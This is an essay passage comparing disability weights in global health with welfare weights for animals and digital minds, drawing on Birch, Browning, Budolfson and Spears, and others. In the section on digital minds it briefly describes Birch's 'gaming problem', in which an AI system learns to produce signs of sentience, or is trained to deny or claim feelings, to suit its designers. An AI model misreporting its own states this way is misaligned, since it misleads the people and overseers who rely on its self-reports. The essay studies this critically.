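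Ambitious Impact appears to use Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges when it estimates cost-effectiveness. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, and the Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants, appear to do the same.

The weights matter most in comparisons between very different animals. Brobin gives the example of the writer Matthew Adelstein, who has used the estimates to argue that the Shrimp Welfare Project is the world's most effective charity. In the original results, the mean for shrimp was six times the median, so using the mean instead of the median would make the charity's benefits in DALY-equivalents six times as large. The range of estimates doesn't affect a comparison between two reforms for hens, because the same weight applies to both.

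Fischer has said that he never took the precise numbers very seriously. In Rethink Priorities' announcement of the book, he stands by the more modest claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than human ones. That claim can support spending more on farm animals than most funders do, but not a ranking that depends on the second digit of a median.

### Digital minds

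Work on digital minds has mainly addressed whether they could have welfare and how much they could have in principle. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that a software mind could gain far more welfare than a human from the same resources. It might run faster than a brain, copy itself easily, or have pleasures more intense than any that evolution produced. They call such beings "super-beneficiaries" but don't estimate their welfare range.

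Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some decisions may not need that number. They consider a future in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Judged by total welfare, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. If the economy has grown enormously, humans could also live well on their 0.01%. The approach depends on that abundance, so it is little help to a funder with a fixed budget today.

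In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues focus on how likely AI systems are to have welfare at all, and do not propose a welfare weight. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for evidence of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies for treating them with an appropriate level of concern.

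In 2025 Rethink Priorities developed a Digital Consciousness Model, which combines different theories of consciousness to assess the potential moral relevance of AI systems. Rethink Priorities also produced what it describes as the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds could exist by 2050. An analyst could use a probability of consciousness and a number of minds in the DALY-equivalent calculation, but she would still need a welfare range, which none of these four pieces of work supplies for any existing or future system.

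The trait method would be hard to extend to digital minds. A hen that avoids a place where she was hurt provides some evidence about pain, because nobody taught her to imitate an animal in pain. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe anxiety fluently whether or not it feels any.

How much time a digital mind experiences, and how many minds there are, are also uncertain. In an invented example, a system has a 1% chance of being sentient and the same welfare range as a human, and it spends a calendar year in a condition that lowers its welfare by a tenth of that range. That comes to 0.001 DALY-equivalents. If the system runs 1,000 times as fast as a brain and subjective time is what counts, the figure is 1. If 1,000 copies run at that speed at once and each is a separate being, the total is 1,000.

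## Where the comparison with disability weights holds and where it fails

One part of a cross-species weight closely resembles a disability weight, and the other has no counterpart in global health. Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, separate the two in a formula for the average welfare of a species' members over their lives:

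welfare = capacity × lifespan × quality of life

Capacity means how much welfare a member of the species can have per unit of time, relative to a human. Quality of life is the share of that capacity the animal reaches, and it works like 1 minus a disability weight. If a hen reaches 0.3 of her capacity in a cage and 0.6 in a barn (invented figures), moving her to the barn gains 0.3 of a hen-year at full capacity for each year she lives there. Curing a condition with a disability weight of 0.3 likewise gains 0.3 of a healthy year for each year the person would have had it.

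Weights for welfare capacity convert hen-years into human years. Disability weights involve no such conversion, because the DALY counts a year of full health the same for everyone. Their history is therefore a much better guide to disputes about quality of life than to disputes about capacity.

### What the two kinds of weight have in common

Analysts multiply both disability weights and welfare weights by large populations, so a small error in a weight can become a large error in the total. If the quality-of-life weight for caged hens is wrong by 0.01, the estimate for 100 million hens is wrong by a million hen-years every year.

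Disability weights and welfare weights also both depend on how the condition is described. The weight for deafness rose sharply once its description mentioned social difficulties. A panel might give a better score to "a caged hen with food, water and shelter" than to "a hen who cannot nest or perch", even if both phrases describe the same cage.

Both kinds of weight depend on value judgements as well as evidence. The GBD team chose to measure health instead of welfare, and Rethink Priorities chose to measure only pleasant and unpleasant experiences. The philosopher Birch (2024) points out in *The Edge of Sentience* that Rethink Priorities' choice is a substantive value judgement that many people reasonably reject.

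In both fields, most of the people who set the weights are not the ones the weights describe. Leaving a group out also amounts to giving it a weight of zero in both fields. Budolfson and Spears observe that large policy analyses almost never include animals' wellbeing. Critics of a disputed weight for hens should therefore compare it with zero as well as with the ideal weight, which nobody has.

### No common end point

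GBD respondents may disagree about how many years of blindness are as bad as losing a year of life, but they all know what full health and death are. Death can't fix a common scale for hens and children, because how much welfare each loses by dying depends on their capacity for welfare, which is the quantity in dispute. Fischer acknowledges that there is still no accepted method for comparing welfare between species.

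In *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, the philosopher Heather Browning likens comparing animals' welfare to converting temperatures. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because we know the formula. Animal welfare scientists can build a scale for each animal, but they have no formula for converting between these scales.

She illustrates this with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, and invented scores that combine signs such as heart rate and vocalisation. Paddy's scores range from 15 in her worst conditions to 350 in her best, and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. When they get crayfish, Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. These scores fit two explanations. If both otters have the same welfare range and Paddy is just more expressive, both are about 55% of the way up their own scales and enjoy the meal equally. If the same score means the same intensity of feeling in both, Paddy enjoys it twice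 as much.

Similar brains and shared evolutionary history can support one of these assumptions, most often within a single species. Browning thinks neither is likely to hold when comparing a lion with a lungfish.

Budolfson and Spears try to fill the gap with a measurable trait, such as the number of neurons, raised to a power. They treat the exponent as a value that analysts should vary. With exponents of 1 and 2, one year of human life at full capacity is worth this many years of animal life at full capacity:

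| Group | Exponent of 1 | Exponent of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 344 | about 118,000 |
| Birds | 573 | about 329,000 |
| Fish | 10,750 | about 116 million |

The exponent works much like the slope of the line that anchored the GBD weights, but it can have a far larger effect. A modest change in that slope could nearly double a mild weight, whereas changing the exponent from 1 to 2 divides the value of a mammal's year by 344 and that of a fish's year by more than 10,000. The experience with disability weights therefore greatly understates how much the choice of anchor can change the results.

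Defenders of cross-species weights can reply that the human scale also rests on an unproven assumption, that a healthy year contains equal welfare for every person. Economists make a similar assumption when they treat equal consumption as producing equal wellbeing in everyone. Researchers could adopt such a convention for animals too. Višak (2022) argues that species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive capacities, which would set every capacity in the formula to 1.

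This reply shows that a scale can be useful without a measured anchor. But the human convention has better support, since people have similar brains and can describe their experiences to one another. Browning also warns that weights set by convention may be arbitrary. If a lion at its best feels three times as much as a lungfish at its best, anyone who thinks equal experiences should count equally would be wrong to give the two the same weight.

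*Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* proposes an intermediate view, in which the range of reasonable comparisons is narrow for very similar beings and wide or unlimited for very different ones. On this view, comparing a pig's welfare with a cow's is less of a problem than comparing it with a shrimp's.

### Nobody has been both a human and a hen

A woman who went blind at 40 can compare her life before and after. She may have adapted to blindness or may misremember her earlier life, but she has experienced both conditions. Nobody can compare being human with being a hen in this way. Browning thinks imagining oneself as a member of another species is probably impossible, because what the observer imagined would mostly reflect their own preferences. If two observers disagreed about whether a lion or a lungfish was better off, they would have no further facts to settle it.

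Most GBD respondents had to imagine the conditions they judged, as people judging a hen's life in a cage would. But blind people and their doctors could object if the description of blindness left something out, while hens can't correct a description of their cages. Respondents also know that they could go blind, which gives them a reason to think carefully about blindness that they don't have for the lives of hens. Many of them eat eggs, which could bias their answers. Errors in animal weights are therefore likely to last longer than the history of disability weights would suggest.

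Hens can still provide some of the missing evidence. When a hen has lived in both a cage and a barn, researchers can observe which she prefers and how her behaviour and physiology change. Browning accepts that scientists can measure an individual animal's welfare on its own scale. This evidence comes from the animal in the condition, so the history of disability weights may be too pessimistic a guide for quality of life. It doesn't help with capacity, because a hen can't compare her own pain with a child's.

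### Weights with and without a ceiling

No disability weight can exceed 1, so the years lived with disability in any year can't exceed the number of people alive. This limits how much damage a bad set of weights can do. Weights that compare different kinds of minds have no similar limit, because the number of beings can be enormous and their capacity for welfare might exceed a human's.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider a world with about 10^19 insects. They think it is not unreasonable to suppose that many insects have at least a millionth of an average human's capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. If all of them do, insects together have more than 1,000 times the capacity of all humans. With a weight of a billionth, the totals are about equal, and with a weight of a ten-billionth, insects have about an eighth of the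 human total. Researchers cannot tell which of these weights is right, but the choice determines which group counts for more.

A human's weight of 1 isn't necessarily the maximum. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to claim that humans are just above a threshold that gives them priority over all other animals, and that no future being could have priority over humans.

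Disability weights and welfare weights also have different effects on those they are applied to. Lowering the disability weight for blindness reduces the value of a cure but increases the value of saving a blind person's life. Lowering the welfare capacity assigned to hens reduces the value of better housing, veterinary care and longer life, all at once. If that capacity is set to zero, hens are left out of the calculation, whereas a person whose condition has a disability weight of zero is counted as fully healthy.

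Global health's experience with disability weights is too optimistic a guide to setting welfare weights, because disputes about disability weights usually concerned part of a life's value rather than all of it. But not every decision needs a precise estimate of welfare capacity. Browning argues that analysts need only enough confidence for the purpose at hand. Budolfson and Spears suggest testing a policy under several exponents and doubt that choosing a single one is desirable.

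Suppose a policy takes away one year of human life and adds years of wild mammal life, all at full capacity. With every exponent in the table, the policy does more harm than good if it adds fewer than 344 mammal years, and more good than harm if it adds more than about 118,000. Between those figures, the answer depends on the exponent. This range spans a factor of 344, whereas the weights for blindness in recent surveys differed by a factor of about five. Testing several values can settle some comparisons between species, but it will leave many more open.

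### Reports and numbers of digital minds

The people who train a digital mind can influence what it reports about itself. Birch describes a "gaming problem" in which an AI system or its designers learn which signs count as evidence of sentience and produce them for that reason. He recommends discounting any sign that may have arisen this way. A company could train a system to deny suffering because a welfare weight might increase the company's costs, or to claim to have feelings because customers like a companion that seems to care.

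Health surveys also had biased respondents, and specialists campaigned for conditions in their own fields, but no company could train all the respondents to give the answer it wanted. Researchers could ask deaf people about their lives and learn what a description of deafness had left out. Asking a trained AI system more questions may only reveal more of its training, so the history of disability weights is too optimistic a guide to how much researchers can learn by asking.

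Birch suggests looking instead for evidence inside the system, in the form of computational features that theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available to many specialised processes. He would treat a system as possibly sentient if it had learned to recreate such a feature without anyone designing it to. This approach avoids relying on the system's statements about itself, but it depends on disputed theories. It also provides evidence about whether the system feels anything, rather than how intensely.

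Digital minds could eventually make welfare comparisons easier. If researchers found a way to trust a system's reports, they might run the same mind under two conditions and ask it to compare them, which they can't do with a human and a hen. The history of disability weights would then be too pessimistic a guide.

The number of digital minds can also change in response to their welfare weight, whereas giving deafness a higher disability weight doesn't create more deaf people. Suppose a public fund divides money between groups in proportion to their numbers multiplied by their welfare weights. If it serves 1,000 people with a weight of 1 and 1,000 digital minds with a weight of 0.01, the digital minds receive about 1% of the money. If their owner makes enough copies to bring their number to 100,000, they receive half. Cutting their weight to 0.001 would reduce their share to about 9%, but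 they would receive half again if the owner increased their number to a million.

Farmers can breed more hens, but raising them takes time and feed, and farmers do it mainly to sell eggs and meat. GBD researchers could treat the number of people with a condition as independent of the condition's weight, so their experience provides no warning about cases where the number depends on the weight.

A utilitarian might answer that if each copy can suffer, its suffering matters as much as it would if the population had grown in some other way. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find that the framework in Jeff Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* seems consistent with some extreme results. In one, people live modestly as maintenance workers on a planet covered in server farms, which have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AI minds.

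The utilitarian reply works only if the weight is roughly right. Even then, the fund's formula would let whoever owns the most computers decide how other people's money is spent. Rules about who may create such minds, and who must pay for their care, would address this problem more directly than lowering the weight. Birch proposes licences for companies that try to create potentially sentient AI or run even a small risk of doing so.

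### Who should decide

Birch rejects the idea that experts should find a common unit and then calculate the best policy. Some economists favour the WELLBY as such a unit, which adjusts years of life for wellbeing much as the QALY adjusts them for health. Birch asks whether a dog's WELLBY should be worth the same as a human's or seven times as much, and finds no sufficient reason to favour any rule. He calls it the "tyranny of expert values" when experts build such a rule into their advice without public scrutiny. He thinks professional ethicists can explain a conflict between values but have no special authority to resolve it.

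In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) proposes that experts first judge whether a being is a "sentience candidate", rather than whether it is sentient. A sentience candidate has a realistic possibility of sentience, and there is enough evidence to design precautions for it. Panels of ordinary citizens would then decide which precautions are proportionate. Each panel would ideally have at least 150 members who resemble the wider population.

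The panel would apply four tests. If it were considering a ban on boiling crabs alive without stunning them first, it would ask:

- whether such a ban is ethically and legally permissible in principle
- whether it would reduce the risk of suffering enough
- whether it would impose more cost than is reasonably necessary
- whether it would be consistent with how the law treats other animals

The members could answer all four questions without deciding how many crabs are worth one human.

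This proposal combines the Geneva panel's long discussions with the later surveys of the public, which the makers of disability weights tried separately. In public dialogues on genome editing in 2021 and 2022, Birch found that members of the public deferred to experts on the science but often disagreed with them about values. Some worried that making animals resistant to disease would help entrench intensive farming. This is encouraging, though it is one participant's impression of a single set of meetings.

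He would leave lawmaking to elected representatives, who could accept, change or reject a panel's recommendations. He wouldn't leave the whole question to them, because parties have strong reasons to favour people who vote. Referendums involve everyone but are hard to repeat whenever new evidence appears.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that the panels would work, because 150 people can't all take part properly in one discussion and many would need long study to understand the science of consciousness. Somebody also has to choose which policies the panel considers, and experts would regain much of their influence if they did the choosing. Birch partly answers the first objection by dividing the panel into small groups that reconvene to vote. He also limits the panel's main task to questions about values, but the objection about who sets the agenda is harder to answer.

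Human panels may also favour humans. Birch would let a panel add members to represent groups that its decision affects, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this is optional and probably inadequate. They imagine giving each species seats according to its population, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience. If insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, they would get about 100 seats for every seat given to humans. Few people would accept such a panel, but the calculation shows that choosing a panel's members already involves deciding how much animals count.

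The commentary *Sentience and society* raises a different concern, that Birch's division of labour doesn't sufficiently account for value judgements within the science. For example, how much evidence should make a crab a sentience candidate depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. The history of disability weights supports this, since the descriptions and question the researchers chose strongly affected the public's answers.

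The four tests are also better suited to regulation than to dividing a budget. A panel can require restaurants to stun crabs without comparing crabs with people, but a donor dividing $1 million between hens and children has to make some comparison. Birch expects panel members to use their own values when they weigh different kinds of harm. If a panel divided the donor's budget this way, its decision would imply a rate of exchange between hens and children, even if the rate was left unstated.
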